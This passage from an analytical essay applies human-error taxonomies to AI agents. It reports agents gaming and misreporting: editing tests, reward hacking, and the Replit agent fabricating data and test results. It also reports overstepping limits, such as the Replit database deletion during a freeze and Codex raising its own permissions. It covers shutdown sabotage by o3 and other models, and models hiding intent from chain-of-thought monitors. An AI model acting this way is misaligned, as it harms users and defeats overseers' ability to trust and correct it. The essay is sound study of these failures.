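Song and colleagues attribute these failures to distraction. They found that the models could apply the rules correctly in isolation but had more difficulty when the context contained other information. This is good evidence that the models could understand the rules, but weaker evidence that distraction caused every breach, because testing a rule in isolation may also remove the customer who wants the change. A human clerk might likewise know the policy and still break it for an insistent passenger. Distraction more easily explains the wrongful refusals,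 since they do not help the customer, but Song and colleagues do not report how many there were.

Their remedy was to have the booking software check the rules and show the agent which reservations it could change. On the airline tasks used to develop the remedies, GPT-4.1 had three domain rule violations before the changes and three afterwards. Three cases are too few to judge the remedy. The researchers also recorded only the first failure in each run, so fixing earlier failures could have exposed later ones.

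*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) groups ten failure modes under reasoning, control flow and action. "Instruction unfollowing" is a reasoning failure, defined as a departure from instructions that produces output inconsistent with the task. "Action mismatch", in which an agent's action contradicts its reasoning, resembles a slip in safety science, in which a person's action departs from their plan. "Context miss", in which the agent overlooks relevant information from earlier in the run, resembles a lapse.

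Their diagnostic tool looks for an action mismatch by comparing each action with the purpose of the step before it. It flags a mismatch if

aligned(purpose of previous step, action, tool, tool inputs) = false

where a language model judges whether the action is aligned. An agent that meant to run a test but printed the command instead should fail this check. An agent that planned to edit the test and then edited it could pass, because it did what it had planned. Reason's question about whether the actions went as planned gives the same answer for a deliberate shortcut. He then needed a separate question about whether the person had knowingly departed from a rule, and Bi and colleagues' taxonomy has no equivalent.

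### Where the edited test would go

The table gives the most likely category in each scheme for the agent that edits a failing test to make it pass, based on each scheme's definitions. In this example, the agent's instructions prohibited changes to the test files, and no attacker was involved.

| Scheme | Whose intent separates the categories? | Most likely category for the edited test |
|---|---|---|
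| Microsoft and Harvard, 2019 | The attacker's | Reward hacking, an unintended failure |
| Microsoft's agent taxonomy, 2025 and 2026 | Mostly the attacker's | No clear category |
| OWASP's agentic list | The attacker's, and perhaps the agent's | Rogue Agents |
| AgentDoG2 | The attacker's, if there is one | Endogenous goal drift |
| MAST | Nobody's | Disobey task specification |
| TRAIL | Nobody's | Instruction non-compliance |
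| Aegis | Nobody's | Domain rule violation or failure to follow user instructions |
| Bi and colleagues' taxonomy | Nobody's | Instruction unfollowing |

If the agent had instead lost the instruction during a long session, its label could stay the same in all four debugging taxonomies. That may be acceptable if one repair works for both causes, such as making the test files read-only. But repeating the instruction might help an agent that had lost it and do little for one that training had rewarded for passing tests by any means. An engineer who sees only the label "instruction unfollowing" would not know which problem to fix.

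If nobody had prohibited changes to the test files, the agent would not have disobeyed an explicit instruction, but it would still have defeated the purpose of the test. The 2019 list covers this case as reward hacking, which depends on the designer's true aim rather than a stated rule. To classify it under the debugging taxonomies, an annotator would have to treat the purpose of the test as one of the task's requirements.

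Successful shortcuts can also be missing from the data. Song and colleagues analysed only failed runs, so their sample would have excluded any run in which an agent cheated and was scored as successful. Bi and colleagues built one of their data sets by taking runs that had completed their tasks and inserting faults, including departures from instructions. Each inserted fault has a known label, but these examples cannot show why an agent would depart from an instruction on its own. A run that had succeeded by editing a test could also enter such a data set as an example of correct work.

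## What does "intentional" mean in each scheme?

In most AI schemes, "intentional" describes the harm or the purpose behind it. Safety science separates errors from violations by a different test, which is whether someone knowingly broke a rule. An intent field can stand for any of four questions:

1. Whose intent matters?
2. Did that person or system mean to do what they did?
3. Did they knowingly break a rule?
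4. Did they want the harm, or at least foresee it?

A field whose only values are "intentional" and "unintentional" merges these questions. Even if everyone agrees whose intent matters, the other three questions have seven possible combinations of answers. In one, the person did not mean to act, and so cannot have knowingly broken a rule or aimed at the harm. In the other six (2 × 3), the person meant to act. They either knowingly broke a rule or did not, and they either wanted the harm, foresaw it without wanting it, or did neither. The table gives an example of each combination.

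| Example | Meant to act? | Knowingly broke a rule? | Harm | Reason's category | MIT intent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forgetful technician | No | No | Neither wanted nor foreseen | Lapse | Unintentional |
| A physician who uses the wrong dose formula | Yes | No | Neither wanted nor foreseen | Mistake | Unintentional |
| The hurried technician | Yes | Yes | Neither wanted nor foreseen | Violation | Unintentional |
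| A company that knows its scheduling software will disrupt workers' lives | Yes | No | Foreseen | No clear category | Intentional |
| The ship's engineers who discharged oily water | Yes | Yes | Foreseen | Violation, or sabotage if foresight counts as intent | Intentional |
| Railway workers who "worked to rule" | Yes | No | Wanted | Malicious compliance | Intentional |
| A worker who wrecks a machine out of spite | Yes | Yes | Wanted | Sabotage | Intentional |

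The MIT field groups the hurried technician with the forgetful one, and the ship's engineers with the spiteful worker. Both groupings are correct under Slattery and colleagues' definition, but they hide the distinction that Reason introduced the category of violations to capture.

### Schemes that separate the questions

Computer engineers had a more detailed scheme long before the current AI taxonomies. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, classify faults, which they define as the judged or supposed causes of errors in a system's state. They use eight viewpoints with two options each. That would give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but many make no sense, and they consider 31 likely. Three of the viewpoints concern the people involved:

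- objective, which is malicious if someone meant to cause harm;
- intent, which is deliberate if someone meant to do the act;
- capability, which separates accidents from faults due to a lack of professional competence.

The hurried technician's act is therefore deliberate and non-malicious. Avižienis and colleagues give the similar example of an operator who deliberately violates a procedure without realising that this could do damage. They also include developers' decisions to accept a weakness to save money or keep a system fast. A 1992 book from the same project introduced intentional malicious faults, and the next major revision added intentional faults without malice.

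The scheme still does not give rule-breaking its own class. Its deliberate faults include every intended action that turns out to be wrong, so the physician with the wrong formula falls into the same class as the hurried technician. The ship's engineers are also hard to place. Their fault is non-malicious because they did not aim to pollute, but Avižienis and colleagues describe people who commit deliberate, non-malicious faults as not realizing at the time what their decision would cause.

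*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise has separate dimensions for intent, competency and entity, along with four others. Here competency describes the AI model, which is competent if it succeeds at something people do not want and incompetent if it fails at something they do want. Chin codes the risk that someone uses AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intentional, competent and human.

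Chin's competency dimension could help separate two of the coding agents. One edits a failing test, which nobody wanted, and succeeds. The other loses the instruction to run a test and so fails to do something its developers wanted. The distinction is imperfect because the first agent also fails to write working code. The intent dimension would not help, because both agents would probably count as unintentional. Chin describes it as a choice between accident and misuse, and the measures listed for intentional risks, such as checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious use, are aimed at people.

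In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already criticized the choice between accident and misuse. They describe misuse as unethical use, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They argue that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They propose adding a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and competition that made the harm likely. Understanding these conditions may be more useful than identifying what triggered the harm.

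Their main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off on purpose because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

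The engineers did not want anyone to die, so this was not misuse. "Accident" fits the crash but leaves out that they had deliberately turned the brake off. Under the 2004 fault taxonomy, their decision is a deliberate, non-malicious development fault. It would also be a violation in Reason's sense if a rule required the brake to be on.

Shah and colleagues chose Google DeepMind's four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) partly by which actor has bad intent. A structural risk is one that no person or AI intends and that develops slowly enough for people, in principle, to counteract it. Misalignment differs from a mistake in that the AI system "knew" it was causing harm its developers did not intend.

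Shah and colleagues define this knowledge through the reasons for an output. An intrinsic reason is a factor present in the system or its training, which the system could in principle predict. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the system cannot put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, the harm has an extrinsic reason and the joke is a mistake. A power cut is also a mistake if an agent causes it by overloading a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.

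This boundary differs from the one between errors and violations. Shah and colleagues remark that everything a human "knows", in their sense, would include unconscious biases. The Welsh bus driver who took a double-decker under a low bridge was following a habit from driving a single-decker. He arguably "knew" the habit in this sense, because it was a factor inside him, but Reason treats the case as a slip.

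The definition also conflicts with how other schemes label the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues count a lending algorithm biased against minority groups as misaligned, and its harm as "knowing", because something inside the model changes how it evaluates those applicants. MIT's coders usually labelled such discrimination "AI, unintentional".

The schemes define "mistake" differently. For Reason, it is an intended action based on an inadequate plan. For Avižienis and colleagues, it is an unintended action that the person is not aware of, which is closer to Reason's slips and lapses. For Shah and colleagues, it is harm that an AI system did not know it would cause.

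### The schemes side by side

The next table shows how each scheme treats the four questions. "Not recorded" means that the answer makes no difference to the category.

| Scheme | Whose intent? | Was the act intended? | Did someone knowingly break a rule? | Was the harm wanted or foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason's categories | The person who acted | Separates slips and lapses from other acts | Separates violations from errors | Wanting harm separates sabotage from violations |
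| Avižienis and colleagues | The developer's or operator's | Separates deliberate from non-deliberate faults | Only an example of a deliberate fault | Wanting harm makes a fault malicious |
| MIT causal fields | Whoever pursues the goal, which may not be the entity recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Expecting the outcome is enough |
| CSET's first scheme | Someone responsible for the system | Not recorded | Not recorded | Depends on whether they expected the system's behaviour |
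| CSET's second scheme | The developer's, and perhaps the deployer's | Not recorded | Not recorded | Depends on whether they built or used the system to do harm |
| Hoffmann | The developer's, user's or attacker's | Not recorded | Not recorded | Wanted harm is intentional, and doubtful cases are unintentional |
| Microsoft and Harvard, 2019 | The attacker's | Not recorded | Unauthorised access, recorded separately for attacks | Depends on the aim of subverting the system |
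| Microsoft's agent taxonomy | Mostly the attacker's | Not recorded | Not recorded | The type of harm matters, not whether anyone wanted it |
| OWASP's Rogue Agents | The agent's or an attacker's | Not recorded | Departure from authorised scope, knowing or not | "Malicious" is one part of the definition |
| AgentDoG2's goal drift | The attacker's, if there is one | Not recorded | Departure from clear limits, judged from visible plans | Not recorded |
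| MAST and similar debugging schemes | Nobody's | Mostly not recorded | Departure from instructions, knowing or not | Not recorded |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | The user's for misuse, the designer's for accidents | Not recorded | Not recorded | Malice is the clearest sign of misuse |
| Shah and colleagues | The user's or the AI's, compared with the developer's | Not recorded | Conflict with the developer's intent, whether or not there is a rule | The user must intend harm, or the AI must "know" of it |
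| Chin | Mostly the user's | Not recorded | Not recorded | Separates misuse from accidents |

Only Reason's categories depend directly on whether someone knowingly broke a rule. Several schemes for AI agents record departures from instructions or limits, but not whether they were knowing. Most of the others depend on what someone wanted or expected to happen. These schemes therefore classify a deliberate shortcut without malice in different ways. It is "unintentional" if the label refers to the harm, "deliberate or expected" if managers knew how the system would behave, and simply a failure to follow instructions if an engineer is debugging an agent.

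Deliberate departures from rules are very common at work, and most happen because people want to complete the task, according to *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from Ireland's safety regulator, the HSA.

A good reason to organise AI schemes around malice is that attackers adapt to defences and faulty sensors do not, so they call for different protection. This is why Shah and colleagues pay attention to which actor has bad intent. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most AI mistakes, much as it does with human ones. But organising by malice puts a wide range of non-malicious conduct under one heading, including conduct that testing alone may not change. For example, testing the Uber car's brake more thoroughly would have done little good, because the brake was switched off.

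### Negligence and recklessness

In law, broadly, a person is reckless if they knowingly take a risk without good reason, and negligent if they fail to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Both ideas concern the fourth question because they describe someone's attitude to possible harm, and neither requires a broken rule. The Uber engineers could have been reckless even if no rule mentioned the brake. The divers who ignored the emergency procedure on Piper Alpha broke a rule but were neither reckless nor negligent.

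A violation can be reckless or negligent. If the hurried technician knew that skipping the step might let a fault through and skipped it anyway, the act looks reckless. If the technician never thought of that risk, the act was at most negligent. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason argues that people weigh the immediate benefits of breaking a rule against drawbacks that seem remote. He doubts that the Chernobyl operators or the crew of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* would have acted as they did if they had believed disaster would follow, and suggests that they may not have been able to imagine it. If he is right, many violations are closer to negligence than to recklessness.

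The MIT definition does not separate the two. An outcome that someone thinks possible but unlikely is foreseen in a sense, but it is not expected. Suppose the skipped step lets a fault through 2 per cent of the time. On any one evening, a fault is unexpected. A technician who skips the step 100 times has a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

of letting at least one fault through, assuming the occasions are independent. The fault is then unintentional if the coder considers one evening and arguably intentional if the coder considers the habit. Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, its developer has no reason to expect harm in any particular conversation but should expect about ten cases in every million.

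Hoffmann counts negligent and reckless harm as unintentional by default, but suggests that future work could represent intent in more detail. Avižienis and colleagues do separate one related cause, incompetence, which they apply to individuals, teams and whole organisations. They warn that deciding whether someone was incompetent will probably take a board of inquiry or a court. A volunteer who labels incidents from press reports has far less evidence than either.

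In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that the usual vocabulary makes this problem worse. He objects that "accident" suggests an unpredictable event, when the danger may have been obvious but not taken seriously. He also points out that "intend" could mean either seeking an outcome or merely knowing it was likely, and he holds that a known side effect is not an accident.

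Several people who replied to Krueger disagreed about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes argued that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. These replies weaken the claim that "accident" excuses anyone, but they do not give negligence its own category. Rob Bensinger raised a more practical objection, that if such a category were called "recklessness", researchers who did not feel reckless might conclude that their own work carried little risk.

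### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent and posting about it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly ignored repeated instructions not to make changes, produced fake data and fabricated test results. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

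The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that includes database changes, and LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database and called this unacceptable. According to Fortune, he announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. These changes suggest that the freeze had been an instruction, with no technical lock to enforce it.

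Why the agent ran the command is much less certain. Gizmodo reports that it had found what looked like an empty database and later "admitted" to having panicked. In another answer, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". These answers are poor evidence of what happened inside the agent, because it gave them after the event, in reply to Lemkin's questions, and it was wrong about the rollback.

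Existing records classify the case differently. The AI Incident Database gives it the machine-assigned MIT labels "AI", "unintentional" and "lack of capability or robustness". At least 127 other incidents in the database are labelled "AI, intentional", but this one is not, even though the agent reportedly acted against repeated instructions. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry, attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse". Nobody seems to have used the agent to do harm, so "misuse" is hard to justify under any of the definitions above. The entry also describes the data loss as permanent, but Lemkin recovered the data.

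The table gives the most likely label in each scheme and the missing fact that could change it. Some of these schemes were made for risks, not incidents, so their labels are approximate.

| Scheme | Most likely label | Missing fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason's categories | Lapse, mistake or violation, if they apply to an agent at all | Whether the agent had lost the instruction, misunderstood it or disregarded it |
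| Avižienis and colleagues | Non-malicious development fault in Replit's platform | Whether Replit knowingly accepted the lack of separation between databases |
| MIT causal fields | AI, unintentional | Whether the agent expected to destroy data |
| CSET's first scheme | Accident | Whether anyone responsible at Replit expected such behaviour |
| CSET's second scheme | Not designed to do harm | Whether anyone built or deployed the agent to destroy data |
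| Hoffmann | AI failure | Whether an attacker interfered |
| Microsoft and Harvard, 2019 | Unintentional failure | Whether an attacker interfered |
| Microsoft's agent taxonomy | Probably harmful prioritisation, a safety failure | What the agent was trying to achieve, and whether an attacker had redirected it |
| OWASP's agentic list | Rogue Agents | Whether the agent was malicious or compromised, as the formal definition requires |
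| AgentDoG2 | Perhaps endogenous goal drift | What the agent's visible plan contained before the command |
| MAST and similar debugging schemes | Failure to follow instructions | None about intent |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Whether competition led Replit to release the agent without stronger safeguards |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake | Whether the reason for the deletion lay in the agent or in information it lacked |
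| Chin | AI, unintentional, incompetent | Whether the deletion was a step the agent carried out successfully towards an unwanted goal |

A log of the agent's instructions and reasoning just before the command would settle more of these doubts than any other record. If it showed that the agent had considered the freeze, concluded that the database was empty and gone ahead, Reason's scheme would call that a violation, if it applied to agents, because the agent knowingly broke a rule without expecting harm. The MIT label would stay "unintentional" because the agent didn't expect harm. If the log instead showed that the freeze was no longer in the text the agent was working from, Reason's scheme would call the failure a lapse, and the MIT label would still be "unintentional".

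Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the harm might have had both an intrinsic and an extrinsic reason. The reason was intrinsic if the agent disregarded an instruction it still had, while missing information was an extrinsic reason if the agent's queries came back empty because of a fault elsewhere. The definitions do not specify which label applies when both were necessary for the harm.

We would learn less from the log about Replit's own decisions. In the 2004 fault taxonomy, an outside fault usually needs an existing weakness to do harm, and developers sometimes leave such a weakness on purpose to save money or for convenience. The connection between the development agent and the production database was such a weakness. If Replit's engineers knew about it and released the agent anyway, the fault was deliberate, and if they overlooked it, it was not. The agent's command is harder to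 classify, because Avižienis and colleagues divide faults into natural ones and those that result from human action. Their taxonomy includes other systems as administrators of a database, but not systems with intent of their own.

A single label also has to cover several acts. The agent deleted records, produced fake data and made a false claim about the rollback, possibly for different kinds of reasons, so "unintentional" could be right for the deletion but wrong for the later acts. The OECD entry describes the fake data as an attempt to cover up the error, which implies a purpose, while the AI Incident Database reports the fake data without giving a motive. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its claim about the rollback or might not have known what was possible.

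The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a similar loss in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a live system and its backups while moving a website to new servers for Alexey Grigorev, the founder of an online data community. The summary attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards and mentions no instruction that the agent ignored, whereas the Replit summary begins with the ignored instructions. Both cases would probably be "AI, unintentional" in the MIT fields, so a researcher looking for agents that broke an explicit rule would have to read the descriptions.

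## Can an AI system commit a violation?

An AI system can commit a violation if the term describes how the system responds to a rule and implies nothing about what, if anything, it experiences. Reason's definition, a deliberate departure from a rule, then becomes four conditions that investigators can check:

1. The rule was available to the system when it acted.
2. The system represented the rule as applying to what it was doing.
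3. The system could have complied.
4. The departure served a goal.

A few recorded cases probably meet all four, though most records contain too little to tell.

A coding agent might edit a failing test even though its instructions prohibit changes to the test files. An investigator can check the log to see whether the prohibition was still in the text the model was processing or the software had dropped it to shorten a long session.

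It is harder to show that the system represented the rule as applying, because an instruction can be present without having any effect. Investigators can look for the rule in the agent's chain of thought. They can also run the task many times with and without the rule. If the agent edits the test in 10 per cent of runs with the rule and 60 per cent without it, the rule usually has an effect, although it may have had none in the runs where the agent broke it. If the rate is the same either way, the agent may have missed the rule or disregarded it.

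Repeated runs can also show whether the agent could have complied, because it may leave the test alone in some of them. An agent can comply without completing the task. No honest solution passes the altered tasks in ImpossibleBench, but an agent can still stop and report the problem, as the British shunters could have obeyed their rule by leaving the wagons uncoupled.

The last condition excludes departures that achieve nothing, such as overwriting a test file because of a mistyped file name. To apply it, investigators need an account of intention that works for machines.

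### Intention without consciousness

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using what an agent believes its actions will cause and how much it values those outcomes. It defines intended actions and intended outcomes separately.

An agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and expected none of the alternatives to be better. Someone who has an epileptic seizure had no alternative, so they did not intend it. If someone acts with a gun to their head, whether they intended the action depends on whether the person modeling the situation counts refusal as an alternative. Similarly, if a coding agent is instructed to make a test pass, someone has to decide whether reporting failure was an alternative.

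An agent intended an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this idea into a counterfactual test. They ask whether another action would have been just as good for the agent if that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In simplified form, the agent intended outcome O if

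E[U | chosen action] ≤ E[U | other action, with O guaranteed]

where U is the value to the agent and E is the average weighted by probability. If O combines several outcomes, all of them must be necessary for the condition to hold, which keeps side effects out.

Suppose a passing test is worth 10 points to the coding agent and the effort of editing the test file subtracts 1 point. Editing is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 points, and handing in the code with the test still failing is worth 0. The table shows how these values change if one result is certain whatever the agent does.

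| Guaranteed result | Value of editing the test | Value of handing in the code unchanged | Did the agent intend this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | – |
| The test passes | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| A user receives faulty software | 9 | 0 | No |
| Someone breaks the rule on test files | 9 | 0 | No |

If the test will pass anyway, the agent has no reason to edit it. But the agent still gains by editing the test if a user will receive faulty software anyway or someone else will break the rule, so those two results are side effects, even if the agent expected them.

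This seems to leave out the departure from the rule, which people who commit violations usually intend. The definition of an intended action covers this departure. The agent intended the edit because it could have handed in the failing code but expected to gain less by doing so. If it also represented the edit as prohibited, the edit was a violation. The edit would have been sabotage if the agent had made it to harm users.

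The ship's engineers who piped oily water into the sea did not intend the pollution under this test, because they would have wanted the pipe even if the oil had been certain to reach the sea by another route. Ward and colleagues' test captures what they call direct intent, which they contrast with indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. The MIT repository's definition is closer to indirect intent because it refers to an "expected outcome".

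None of this requires consciousness, but it does require knowing what the agent believes and values, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore also propose a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes and departs from its usual behaviour only when it benefits. Language models meet these assumptions approximately at best.

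The behavioural test can correct a false impression of intent. In the video game CoinRun, a player runs through a level to collect a coin, which is normally at the far end. One trained agent reliably reached the coin there. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route to collect them, so it passed the test.

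Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, which they instructed to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. These demonstrations show only one exchange for each condition, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently by chance, so comparing many runs would be a firmer test.

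In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused after the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Telling a coding agent that its test will pass anyway could mislead an experimenter in the same way, because the message might change more than the agent's reason to cheat.

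### Plans to cheat in reasoning traces

A chain of thought can provide evidence of a goal without any intervention. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to check the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for reward hacking during coding tasks. They found that this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), reports that such monitoring has caught models subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems.

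A trace that describes a way to pass a test without doing the task is good evidence that the shortcut served a goal. It is evidence of a violation only if a rule also prohibited the shortcut, and reward hacking can occur without such a rule.

There are now many more cases to examine. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by the evaluation organisation METR, reports more than 100 solutions in METR's own tests that METR judged to be cheating. It also includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents in which a developer reports how it tested a model. Thirteen of these involve Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. METR believes most of the incidents it took from public documents happened in real use. It included only those described in enough detail, so the numbers do not show which model broke rules most often.

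### Reports from everyday use

The largest attempt to find such behaviour outside laboratories is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers searched the social network X for posts with screenshots of, or links to, conversations with AI systems. From about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 separate incidents that they call "scheming-related".

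They judged intent largely by ruling out other explanations. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, and only posts that scored at least 5 counted. A score of 5 meant that there was clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than an innocent one. If in doubt, the model had to choose "mundane error". Hoffmann also defaults towards treating doubtful incidents as unintentional.

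Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, a score for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubtful credibility. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. In a trial with 52 posts, two human reviewers reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, but they were rating strength of evidence, which combines intent with severity and credibility.

"Scheming-related" is also a broader category than violation, because it includes misaligned behaviour that involves neither concealment nor a broken rule. In the incident that scored 8, the maintainer of a widely used software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the owner's instructions to the agent did not call for the post. The instructions may not have prohibited it either, so this serious case of unwanted behaviour may not have been a violation.

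A less dramatic case is a better example of a violation. A screenshot shows OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in read-only mode, noting this restriction in its chain of thought and then raising its own permissions and writing a file. The agent could presumably have stopped, and writing the file probably served its task. If the screenshot is genuine and the chain of thought reflects what drove the action, this was a violation in the functional sense.

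In other cases, the post does not show whether a condition for a violation was met. One agent kept deleting emails after its user repeatedly told it to stop. It may have disregarded the messages, but an agent in the middle of a series of actions may not process a new message until the series ends. In that case, the instruction to stop would not have been available to the agent while it was deleting the emails.

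Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive after being asked to clear a cache, which looks like a slip or a mistake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited ability may explain several of the most harmful incidents better than scheming does. They found that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed their first filter increased only 1.7-fold. The rise in incidents could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, but also wider use of agents or better reporting.

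### What a trace leaves out

Reasoning traces are better at confirming a violation than at ruling one out. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which models received a hint that often changed their answers, but their reliance on it appeared in the traces in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. A rule could likewise affect an agent without appearing in its trace, so an investigator who finds no mention of the rule cannot conclude that the agent had lost it.

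Training can make this worse. OpenAI found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, warn that traces may become less useful for detecting misbehaviour as training methods change and models grow. By contrast, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' limited control over their traces as reassuring, because a model that cannot easily shape its reasoning is less able to disguise it.

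Several of the incidents from X include a confession after the event, which is weaker evidence still, as in the Replit case.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Clearer instructions can change some behaviour that looks like defiance. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no explicit instruction to allow it. With that instruction, three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

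Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined this behaviour in 2025 using a similar set-up. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that the next one would trigger a shutdown, so complying meant losing its work. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version | Episodes with immediate compliance |
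|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Given the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every episode, 500 for each model. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but if it were above about 0.3 per cent, 1,000 episodes would rarely pass without a failure.

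Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance. Non-compliance therefore ranged from listing the files in a folder to trying to disable the shutdown script. It also included some models' attempts to comply. Gemini, for example, sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept the shutdown.

The researchers concluded that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions, and that it pointed to a risk of accidents more than to a model with its own agenda. In the first version, Gemini had no rule about shutdown to violate. In the version where it complied 84 per cent of the time, Gemini had the rule and could obey it. In its traces from the other 16 per cent, it mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress, so the departure served a goal. It is unclear whether Gemini represented the shutdown rule as having priority.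 If it did not, it was mistaken about which instruction took priority.

A model may follow a more clearly worded rule because the new wording gives the rule more weight, so its compliance does not prove that it had misunderstood the original. Similarly, a worker who understood a sign but ignored it may obey a direct order from a manager. Asking the model in separate runs which instruction had priority would help distinguish a misunderstanding from a rule that carried too little weight.

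Ambiguity does not explain every result either. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later Palisade paper, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. It found that the clarity of instructions affected resistance, but that models differed greatly. Stricter wording reduced resistance in most of Palisade's tests, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own.

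How strongly a prompt stresses the goal also matters. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team saw scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappear when prompts did not stress the goal's importance. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found models protecting other models from shutdown, and one of them told Fortune that their prompts had not stressed the goal's importance either.

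A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the model had still worked out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and that it complied only because explicit instructions currently carry more weight. One reply was that avoiding shutdown to finish one task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that there was no need to assume such a tendency. A violation does not require a survival drive, though, since the hurried technician only wanted to finish on time.

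Gemini may also have treated the shutdown as part of a test. Without an advance instruction to comply, in 33 per cent of non-compliant episodes it considered in its trace the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the instruction, this share was 89 per cent, or roughly 140 of 160 episodes. If the model took the instruction for part of a puzzle, it may not have represented the instruction as a rule it had to follow. Disobeying in what it believed was a test also would not show that it was willing to disobey in real use.

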